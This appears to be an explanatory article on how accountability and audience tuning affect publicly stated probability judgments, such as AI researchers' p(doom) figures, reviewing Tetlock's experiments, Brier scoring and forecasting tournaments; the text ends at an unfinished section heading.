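# Accountability and audience tuning in publicly stated probability judgments

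## Private credences, stated figures and their audiences

A publicly stated probability judgment is a number that a named person gives, aloud or in writing, for how likely something is to happen. This *stated figure* may differ from the speaker's *credence*, the probability she privately assigns to the claim. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. The two numbers often agree, but a speaker usually knows something about her listeners and may give them a figure higher or lower than her credence. The prospect of facing them may also change her credence before she says anything.

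Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly with judgments other than probabilities. *Accountability* is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's judgment to others. In the early 1980s, Philip Tetlock began publishing experiments on how it affects thinking. *Audience tuning* means fitting a message to what one thinks the audience believes. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported in 1978 that tuning can shift the speaker's own later memory or judgment of the subject toward the message she gave. Psychologists call this the *saying-is-believing effect*.

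The same questions arise about AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. His post went out to people both inside and outside AI laboratories. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% figure can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm.

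### What p(doom) refers to

People in the field call such a number a *p(doom)*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes for humanity, and notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. Doom generally includes extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future.

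Time horizons and conditions vary as well. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some possible meanings of the term: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, given that somebody does. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, can honestly answer "50%" with the condition or "20%" without it. King adds that a person may hold two numbers, one from her own reasoning and one that also takes account of everything else, including other people's disagreement.

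A reader's comment under King's post describes a hypothetical conversation where this goes wrong. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither worries much about extinction. Alice says 90% because she has disempowerment in mind, and Bob says 5% because he has extinction in mind, so they appear to disagree about the facts when they don't.

Even when a question is carefully worded, the stated probability can depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, asked different subsets of its respondents different versions of a question about extinction risk in 2023. Asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5%. The median was also 5% when the question set a limit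 of 100 years, but it was 10% when the question named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the outcome cannot be more probable through loss of control than through AI advances overall. Naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome easier to picture.

### Four reasons for a difference

Suppose a researcher tells her colleagues that an event has a 30% probability, and a month later tells a legislative committee 10%. She may have *shaded* the figure, meaning that her credence is still 30% but she said 10% because she expected the committee to dismiss anything higher. Or she may have gone back over her argument because she knew she would have to defend a number, found a weak step and come to believe 10%. In that case the figure she gave the committee is sincere, though the audience still influenced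 it.

The remaining explanations don't depend on the audience. She may have read a new result during the month, in which case she would now tell her colleagues 10% too. Or the two groups may have asked different questions, with her colleagues asking about any permanent loss of control and the committee about extinction by 2040.

Only shading and the change in thinking are audience effects, because in both the figure would change if the listeners were different but the date, evidence and question stayed the same. In real cases the four are seldom so distinct, and several can operate together. The two audience effects also call for different responses. A listener who suspects shading should try to correct for it, but if the speaker lowered her figure after finding a flaw in her own argument, the new figure may be better than the old one.

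Accusations that people shade their public estimates are hard to check. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to a 2017 summary in which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Citing private correspondence with researchers, the commenter claimed that more than 80% of specialists put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. If so, the public figure was lower than what most specialists believed. But nobody else can inspect the correspondence, and 80,000 Hours was giving its own estimate, which may have differed from theirs.

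Comparisons between different people are even weaker evidence. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among surveyed AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several explanations: the audience was self-selected, the organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. The gap of some 45 points could therefore have arisen without anyone adjusting an answer to suit a listener.

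### Why extinction forecasts go unscored

On ordinary questions, shading has a price, because somebody can wait for the outcome and score the forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, explain the *proper scoring rules* that forecasting researchers use for this, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states her true credence. One of them, the Brier score, is a penalty of (X − G)², where G is the stated figure and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster with credence *p* who states G therefore expects a penalty of

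p(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G² = p(1 − p) + (G − p)².

She cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*). The term (*G* − *p*)² is the extra penalty she expects for stating a figure other than her credence, and it is zero only when *G* equals *p*. With a credence of 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 10%. Because the difference is squared, a small departure adds little, only 0.0025 if she says 25%. A forecaster who values her listeners' goodwill more than her score may well accept that increase.

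Scoring also produces a record of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster is well *calibrated*, the events to which she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and habitual shading in one direction will create a gap between her stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Hoga and Lehmann looked for this gap on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that awards reputation points as soon as an answer is known. When the question is whether something will happen before a deadline, a forecaster who expected it may receive points early, while a doubter has to wait for the deadline. Impatient forecasters thus gain by overstating the chance. Among 202 forecasters, events with a stated probability of 25% happened 23.2% of the time when the date of the answer was fixed in advance, and 17.1% of the time when the event could come early. The difference remained after the researchers balanced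 the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question.

Hoga and Lehmann's conclusion that forecasters were misreporting their beliefs may be too strong. By their formula, a forecaster with a credence of 17.1% would benefit from saying 25% only if she valued an early reward at least 60% more than a late one, which seems like a lot of impatience over reputation points. Some of the gap may be honest error about how soon things happen. Still, detecting the problem required a public record of outcomes.

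Extinction forecasts will never have such a record. Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, as described in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die. If that prediction came true, nobody would be left to reward the forecasters who made it.

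Scoring extinction forecasts in the usual way would also reward false reassurance. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares global catastrophe to a firm's bankruptcy. An adviser who can collect her fee only if the firm survives does best to report no risk, whatever she believes. The Brier formula gives the same result. Without the case in which the event happens, the expected penalty is (1 − p)G², which is smallest when the stated figure G is zero.

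Survival does not refute any extinction probability below 100%, and it provides almost no evidence for choosing between the figures most in dispute. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 10% chance within the decade, another gives it 1%, and the decade passes safely. Their figures implied survival with probabilities of 90% and 99%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. If the first expert had said 95% instead, the factor would be about 20, which is real evidence against that figure.

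Researchers have looked for other ways to assess forecasts that nobody can check against outcomes. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size and perhaps learn something from them about larger ones. Other schemes score forecasters against one another. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak. The simplest pays people whose answers match, which rewards audience tuning. For example, a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to write "lynx", since few others will know the species.

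When a forecast won't be scored, other rewards matter more. Harford mentions attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, and both come from listeners. An extinction forecaster who adjusts her figure to suit her audience therefore risks little and may gain something. This doesn't show that she does so, since many people are honest even when they could lie without penalty.

### The charge of invented precision

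Some critics think the number has no meaningful estimate behind it that a speaker could adjust for an audience. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a response to Hubinger's post, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that a rain forecast rests on physics and long records, whereas AI has never caused an extinction from which anyone could work out a rate. On this account, the speaker's reputation is what backs the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly complains that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title assume it is an expert estimate, when neither the expertise nor the evidence exists.

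The usual reply is that a figure can report a belief without being a measured frequency. Gold concedes much of this, calling the numbers subjective credences and accepting that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. "Over 10%" makes it clearer than "a serious risk" would that Hubinger does not think the risk negligible. The critics have a stronger case when they question whether the belief is well founded. Even the survey of AI researchers includes a warning that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly. A number does not guarantee clarity either. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's horizon as the next decade, but a few lines later gives it as 2030.

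A harder form of the objection is that a speaker may have no settled credence to report. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. People who respond like that are probably making up a number on the spot. Specialists who have argued about the subject for years should have a firmer credence, but it may be a range, such as 5% to 30%, rather than a single number. A range gives audience effects more room, because a speaker can offer one audience the low end and another the high end without saying anything she disbelieves.

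### Measuring a shift in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far a figure has moved between audiences when the probabilities are small. An alternative is the *log-odds* of a probability *p*, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A move from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a shift of 0.41 in natural logarithms. A move from 1% to 11% is also ten points, but it raises the odds from 1/99 to about 1/8, a shift of 2.50, about six times as large. The log-odds scale suits beliefs because, under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever a person starts. However, the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so if a speaker tells one audience "zero" and another "1%", the shift is infinite even though she may only have rounded.

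## How people respond when they must justify a view to others

In *Accountability and complexity of thought* (1983), Philip Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues and led some to expect that they would have to justify those positions to another person. According to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, participants who knew the other person's views tended to state positions close to them, while those who did not know considered more sides of each issue in their private notes.

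In another experiment Tetlock published that year, participants acted as jurors judging a fictional murder suspect. People in such tasks often give too much weight to the evidence they read first. Participants were less prone to this error if they knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment, but learning this afterwards did not help.

Psychologists also had evidence that accountability could make people less open-minded. Negotiators who expected to defend a bargain to the people they represented had more trouble reaching compromises, probably because they wanted to look tough. In a 1979 business simulation by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

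In a 1985 chapter, Tetlock tried to explain how people respond when they must justify their views. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, says he pictured the decision-maker as a kind of politician who generally wants to keep the approval and respect of the people she answers to. He also assumed that people avoid mental work when they can. On these assumptions, an accountable person's response depends on what she knows about her audience and what she has already said.

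When someone must justify a view to an audience whose opinions she knows, and she has not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt a view like theirs. Tetlock called this the *acceptability heuristic*. If she does not know their views, she looks for objections that critics on any side might raise and tries to meet them in advance (*pre-emptive self-criticism*). Once she has committed herself, moving toward the audience would look weak and self-criticism would be awkward, so she spends most of her effort finding reasons why she was right (*defensive bolstering*).

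Suppose a researcher tells colleagues that an event has a 30% chance of happening but tells a committee 10%. She may have given the committee the lower figure because she expected them to agree with it (the acceptability heuristic), or because anticipating their objections made her rethink her estimate (pre-emptive self-criticism). If an interviewer later challenges the 10%, she may defend it more confidently than she would have before she stated it (defensive bolstering).

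### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested the three predictions together on 325 people in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989). Participants gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California and a nuclear weapons freeze. One group expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this partner's views, some believed the partner was consistently liberal, and others believed the partner was consistently conservative.

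Participants did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about each issue. The experimenter promised that these notes would remain confidential and go to researchers at another institution. In the other, they rated each policy on 7-point scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, and accountable participants knew that their partner would see the ratings. The order of the tasks varied, but all participants knew before starting whether they had an audience and what kind.

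Two coders scored the notes for *integrative complexity*, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. A participant who called capital punishment barbaric and said nothing more scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to relate the two sides, for example by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. The scale runs to 7, but nobody scored that high. A person can score high or low while defending any position.

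The averages came out as follows. Higher liberalism scores mean more liberal ratings, and 4 is the midpoint of that scale.

| Expected audience | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, ratings first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
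| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When participants wrote their thoughts before giving ratings, those expecting a liberal partner gave ratings 0.69 points more liberal than the group with no audience, and those expecting a conservative partner gave ratings 0.43 points more conservative. Both differences were statistically significant. The conservative shift may have been smaller because the participants were mostly liberal, listing 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. When participants gave their ratings first, the differences between the groups were small and not significant.

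An unknown audience had little effect on the ratings. When people gave their thoughts before their ratings, the average only went from 4.80 to 4.68. This gives little support to the possibility, considered by Tetlock and colleagues, that people would move to the middle of the scale to avoid an argument. The complexity of their thoughts did rise, from 1.56 to 2.05, which was also well above the scores of people facing a liberal or a conservative. Both scores are still low on a scale of 1 to 7. A score of 2 lies between seeing one side of an issue and clearly seeing two, so an unknown audience made people only somewhat less one-sided.

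Among participants who gave their ratings first, accountability had the opposite effect and lowered complexity scores, from 1.64 with no audience to 1.39 with an unknown audience, 1.32 with a liberal one and 1.47 with a conservative one. The drop for the conservative audience is the least certain, since its reported p-value of 0.05 appears to come from a one-sided test. People with no audience scored about the same whichever task came first, so the simplification required both a stated position and the prospect of defending it.

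People's thoughts also matched their ratings more closely when they gave the ratings first. The correlation between the number of liberal thoughts and the liberalism of the ratings was 0.74 when the ratings came first and 0.60 when the thoughts did. We would expect this if people were writing to defend the position they had just taken, but it does not show whether they came to believe it more firmly.

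People who disagreed with their audience sometimes thought more carefully. In the 1983 experiment, people who resisted a known audience thought about the issues in more complex ways than people who went along with it. In the 1989 experiment, participants facing a liberal wrote more complex notes if they held more conservative positions, but liberals facing a conservative showed no similar pattern. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the liberal surroundings, where liberals had less reason to feel that their position needed defending.

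### Changed thinking or changed speech

People who shifted their stated views toward those of a known audience may have been shading their answers, or they may have sincerely changed their minds because they had prepared for the conversation. Someone who spends five minutes imagining how a liberal thinks about the death penalty will probably have more liberal considerations in mind when she rates it.

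The order of the tasks favours the second explanation. Participants who gave their ratings first knew as much about their partner and had as much reason to please them, yet their ratings hardly shifted. If flattery were automatic, as the term "acceptability heuristic" suggests, both groups should have shifted about equally. Tetlock and colleagues had set out both possibilities beforehand and concluded that most of the shift came from participants' efforts to understand their partner's perspective. This counts against Tetlock's earlier view that conforming is the low-effort option.

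The confidential notes also changed with the audience. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue. Those expecting a conservative audience listed 1.49 liberal thoughts and 0.93 conservative ones. Social anxiety, which should be associated with a stronger wish to please, did not predict who shifted.

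To estimate how far these thoughts explained the ratings, the researchers used an analysis of covariance. In effect, they tested whether ratings still differed by audience among people who matched in how many liberal and how many conservative thoughts they had listed. The difference would disappear if changed thoughts accounted for all of it, and would stay the same if participants had thought the same things as everyone else and only told their partner what she wanted to hear. The difference became much smaller but remained significant for both audiences.

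The analysis can't establish that the part of the difference that disappeared was sincere or that the rest was shading. A count of thoughts gives a passing remark the same weight as a decisive argument, so the remaining difference may include real changes of mind that the count did not capture. And a participant who had already decided to please a liberal partner could have used the five minutes to collect liberal talking points. Her notes would then agree with her rating even though her opinion had not changed. Confidentiality makes it less likely that she wrote the notes for show, but people also rehearse in private. The researchers also did not cancel the conversation and ask for people's opinions again, which would have given some idea of whether the new views lasted.

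Complex language raises a similar problem. Researchers score political speech for integrative complexity, and Tetlock said in a Government Executive interview (2017) that presidents score higher when they use many qualifiers such as "however" and "although". A speaker may use these words because she has weighed the other side, or because she wants to offend as few people as possible. The private notes of 1989 are better evidence of thought than a speech, because the partner was never going to read them.

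Both kinds of change probably happen outside the laboratory as well. In a 2011 chapter on intelligence analysts for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers listed ways in which an analyst's audience can vary, including its status, whether its views are known and how well it tolerates dissent. They wrote that any of these could affect what analysts say they think or how they actually think. Speakers may not know which has changed. In the 2017 interview, Tetlock said that people sometimes shift toward an audience unconsciously. If so, even an expert's honest answer about whether she adjusted her figure will not settle whether she did.

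### When accountability improves judgment

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know. The other conditions are that they see the audience as reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how they reach a conclusion than with which one they reach, and entitled to ask for their reasons. This conclusion is narrower than the idea some people took from Tetlock's early experiments, that accountability is good for judgment in general.

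Public statements about AI risk seldom meet these conditions. Legislators often have known positions, earlier episodes can reveal a podcast host's views, and an expert invited because of her p(doom) has already taken a stand. A meeting with unfamiliar specialists before she had settled on a number would come closer to meeting them.

Thinking harder does not always help, either. People who must justify a choice may favour whichever option is easiest to justify. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that consumers who expected to justify their choice of product were more drawn to a compromise between extremes. A forecaster might find a middling probability easier to defend than a very low or very high one, whatever the evidence. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

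Lerner and Tetlock prefer an audience concerned with reasoning, which reflects a distinction between *process accountability*, answering for how one reached a judgment, and *outcome accountability*, answering for whether it proved right. In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) described earlier research on which of these leads to better performance as scant and inconclusive. Extinction forecasts are not scored, so in practice listeners can only ask the forecaster how she got the number.

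People who know their audience's view do not always conform to it. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) primed participants to think about either getting along with others or being accurate. Participants then worked on a business decision after learning which solution another member of their group favoured. That solution was a poor one. Some participants expected to explain their decision to this person. Those who expected to do so and had been primed for accuracy decided independently and made better decisions than everyone else. Participants in the other conditions conformed, including those who had been primed for accuracy but did not expect to explain their decision. Accountability seems to have strengthened whichever goal people already had.

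That would be good news for experts who care about being right, but the evidence is modest. Many priming effects in social psychology have failed to replicate, and a goal that an experimenter has just prompted may not last through a long career among colleagues with strong opinions. The business task also had a better answer for an independent thinker to find, while a researcher who resists pressure to lower her p(doom) gets no such confirmation that she was right.

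### Several audiences at once

Most public statements reach more than one audience. A researcher who testifies to a legislature also speaks to her employer, to colleagues who may watch the recording and to journalists looking for a quotation. If these people disagree, she cannot shift her stated view toward all of theirs.

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) asked staff from several advertising agencies to judge 12 advertisements privately in a simulated meeting. The staff then received research data and predicted, as a number, how much consumers would like each advertisement. Brown varied how informative the data were and whether the staff expected to have to justify their predictions. He then estimated how much weight each person gave to the data and to their own earlier judgments.

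Accountability had opposite effects in different departments. Accountable staff in research and in account services, which deals with clients, relied more on the data than colleagues who did not expect to justify themselves, whereas accountable creative staff relied on it less than other creative staff did. Brown attributes this to each group having its own supervisors in mind. Managers in research and account services tend to favour quantitative analysis, while creative managers tend to favour empathy and personal judgment. If so, their own department was the audience that mattered most to staff. Accountability may therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree, even when its members all see the same numbers.

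Brown did not assign people to departments, so other explanations remain possible. Creative staff may trust their own taste more than researchers trust theirs, and expecting to justify a prediction may have made them think harder and rely on that taste. Either way, to predict which way an expert's figure will move, an observer needs to know whom she feels answerable to, and this may not be the person asking the question. An AI researcher testifying before sceptical legislators could give a higher figure than the legislators would like because her colleagues will read the transcript.

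Accountable staff were also more confident in their predictions, regardless of how accurate the predictions were. This could badly mislead a listener who takes confidence as a sign of careful preparation.

According to Tetlock and colleagues, someone who has to guess at the audience's views can move toward her best guess while also preparing for objections, and so end up with a complicated position near the middle. In a 2000 study of accountability to audiences with conflicting demands, Green, Visser and Tetlock distinguished high-effort searches for complex compromises from low-effort evasion. A forecaster could evade by declining to give a number, or by giving a range wide enough for every listener to find something acceptable in it. Public officials with several legitimate masters often have to rank them, as researchers at the Utrecht University project Accountable Governance point out.

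Organisations sometimes add an audience deliberately. Managers who must face the employees they rate tend to rate them too generously. Sluga suggests making these managers also answer to someone with different preferences, and cites the committees that some firms use to compare ratings across managers. An expert on AI risk could similarly expect questions both from people who think her figure is too high and from people who think it is too low. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that this would work best if she expected these questions before choosing the figure.

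### Replications and other populations

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and reports that accountability has many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. It scores each positive result as 1, each null result as 0 and each negative result as −1, then averages the scores. In an example from Aleksovska's supplement, two positive results and one null give 0.67. This average is a weak summary because it leaves out the size of each effect and gives an experiment with 40 participants as much weight as one with 400. It will also be too favourable if researchers tend to publish their successes.

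*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) cites the review as finding that 83% of the studies took place in laboratories and 73% used mostly student samples. It adds that effects have been consistently larger for students than for professionals. Students may be more compliant and have less of a professional reputation to defend. The audience effects on experienced AI researchers could therefore be smaller than the 1989 results suggest.

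The 2022 study was an attempt to extend Tetlock's Mr Grey experiment to professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, nine pointing to mismanagement and nine away from it. They rated the likelihood of mismanagement on a slider from 0 to 100 and justified their answer. Accountability made no difference in the first two samples, of 86 students and 77 regulators. Debriefings suggested that some participants had missed the instruction that others would assess their judgment.

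The researchers then tried a stronger version on 85 judges and legal professionals, some of whom expected to justify their judgments face to face to peers and professors. Those who expected this recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes. Their reasoning style did not differ significantly from that of the others. Reasoning style was the measure closest to integrative complexity, but it was crude and mainly separated people who listed arguments in bullet points from people who connected them. The study supports the idea that accountability makes professionals pay more attention, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers changed the procedure after the earlier version failed.

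Professional training did not remove bias either. In the first two samples, participants who read the incriminating evidence last thought mismanagement more likely. If anything, this order effect was somewhat larger among the regulators than the students, though the regulators made only half as many factual errors.

Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not replicate the finding that accountability makes people persist with a failing course of action. That finding is one of the main reasons for thinking that defensive bolstering affects decisions as well as thoughts. The failed replication therefore weakens the case that bolstered thoughts lead to stubborn behaviour, though it does not directly contradict the 1989 result, which concerns only what people wrote in the minutes after giving their ratings.

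*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) also reports a null result, from a preregistered experiment in which 3,266 managers at one company rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gaps between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees, and they thought a small sample or inattentive managers were unlikely to explain the result. Because the experiment tested discrimination rather than agreement with an audience, it provides little evidence about Tetlock's three responses. But it is evidence against expecting judgment to improve simply because people know they may have to explain themselves.

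The claim about known audiences rests on a comparison in which people were randomly assigned to give their opinions on the same issues to a liberal, a conservative or nobody. None of these later studies repeated that comparison. Quinn and Schlenker's study came closest, and in it participants' shift toward the audience's views depended on what they were trying to achieve.

The 1989 result is also hard to apply to p(doom) because it concerns attitudes rather than probabilities. A rating of 5.49 on a scale from unfair to fair has no equivalent in log-odds, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether people would lower a 10% estimate to 9% or to 3% for an audience. A rating also needs little defense, whereas a listener who hears "10%" can ask what the number is based on and why it isn't 1%.

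The pressure in the 1989 experiment was mild, since accountable participants expected to talk to only one other participant. They still reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale), although they also enjoyed the experiment more. An expert speaking in public has more to lose, and so more reason to please her audience. But she has usually stated a figure before, and participants who had already stated their views hardly moved toward their audience. If the same is true of experts, audiences should most influence the first p(doom) an expert gives, and experts should mostly repeat that figure later with better arguments.

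## What accountability does to numerical forecasts

The 1989 experiment measured attitudes to capital punishment, which cannot turn out to be false, so it could show people moving toward an audience's view but not whether their judgment improved. With probabilities, researchers can compare what accountable people said with what happened, but they still have to separate two changes that look alike. A forecaster who expects criticism may study the evidence harder and learn something from it, or she may just move her figures toward 50%, where no outcome will make her look very wrong.

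### Caution and knowledge in the Brier score

The Brier score penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that splits the average score over many forecasts into three parts:

average Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

*Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. The forecaster has no influence over it. The other two measures group the events by the figure she gave them. *Calibration error* is the squared gap between that figure and the share of the group that happened, averaged over all her forecasts. *Discrimination* is how well she separates events that happen from events that don't. It is the squared gap between each group's share and b, averaged in the same way.

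A forecaster gives probabilities for 20 events, of which 10 happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. She gives ten of the events a probability of 90% and the other ten 10%. Seven of the first ten happen, and three of the second ten. The first row below gives her score, and the other rows show how it would change with different forecasts.

| Stated figures | Events that happened in each group of ten | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
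|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 7 and 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 60% and 40% | 7 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 80% and 20% | 8 and 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

When she forecasts 90% and 10%, she is overconfident and scores no better than someone who answers 50% to everything. At 70% and 30% her score improves, although she has only moved her numbers closer to 50% and hasn't changed her opinion about which events are likelier. At 60% and 40% she is underconfident. She can reach a score of 0.16 only by knowing more, because she has to swap one event in the unlikely group that happens with one in the likely group that doesn't.

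### Predictions about people

In Tetlock and Kim (1987), *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, participants read real people's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted how the same people had answered 16 others. One group expected to stay anonymous. A second group learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after reading them. The group that knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and had more appropriate confidence in them than the other two groups.

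Accountability must have done more than make people cautious, because the predictions themselves improved. Timing also mattered, as it had for Tetlock's mock jurors. Someone who learns that she will have to defend her p(doom) only after settling on it is in the same position as the third group, which showed no comparable improvement.

Other experiments have found less benefit from accountability. In Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, an experiment with 112 people, accountability improved the match between confidence and accuracy under certain conditions but was unrelated to accuracy itself. This looks more like the case of the forecaster who changes 90% to 70%.

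In a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, participants judged other people's attitudes. Having to justify how they made their judgments (process accountability) improved the calibration of their probabilities, but being held accountable for the results (outcome accountability) did not. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives him a reason to try but no idea how. The benefit of process accountability is not dependable, however. In two later experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), it changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used.

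All of these experiments tested the effect of being accountable. Participants were never told which answer their audience preferred, so they had no position to move toward.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most laboratory tasks last one session, and participants never find out how well they did. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) thought that outcome accountability might have better effects if people had time to learn. They ran their experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could update their answers at any time.

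All of them took a 90-minute training course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome-accountable forecasters answered only for accuracy. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed.
- Process-accountable forecasters answered for how they worked, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not hurt their scores. Half of the score came from behaviour, such as how often they updated and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training.
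- Hybrid-accountable forecasters received both scores, with equal weight.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also counted how often the outside raters changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that led a rater to update |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
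| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

These scores range from 0 to 2 because this version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible answer. Someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate group forecasts. Accuracy differed less between conditions for individual forecasters. Process-accountable individuals were slightly less accurate than outcome-accountable ones by the Brier score, but the difference was not significant by a simpler measure, the distance between forecast and outcome. The two kinds of forecaster did about equally well at the start of the season, and the gap opened on later questions, as one would expect if the outcome-accountable forecasters were learning from their results.

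Part of the advantage may be due to better feedback. Process-accountable forecasters learned the outcome of each question but did not see a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. They may also have focused on earning points. In every group, people who reported using the training methods were more accurate, yet the group with the greatest incentive to report using them was the least accurate. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that different guidelines might have worked better.

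The evidence that any accountability is better than none is weaker. In a separate comparison, a group with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group. The paper describes assignment to the first group as random in one place and not random in another. Forecasters in that group also had no training and received no feedback. Lack of training probably wasn't the reason for their poor score, since untrained people who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, slightly better than trained ones. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback.

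The explanations are the part of the experiment closest to public debate. When raters updated after reading one, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time. Process accountability made forecasters more persuasive, so they helped more raters, but the average improvement among raters who updated was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. An expert who has often had to explain her p(doom) may similarly be more convincing than a colleague who hasn't, without having a better estimate.

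### Underconfident intelligence analysts

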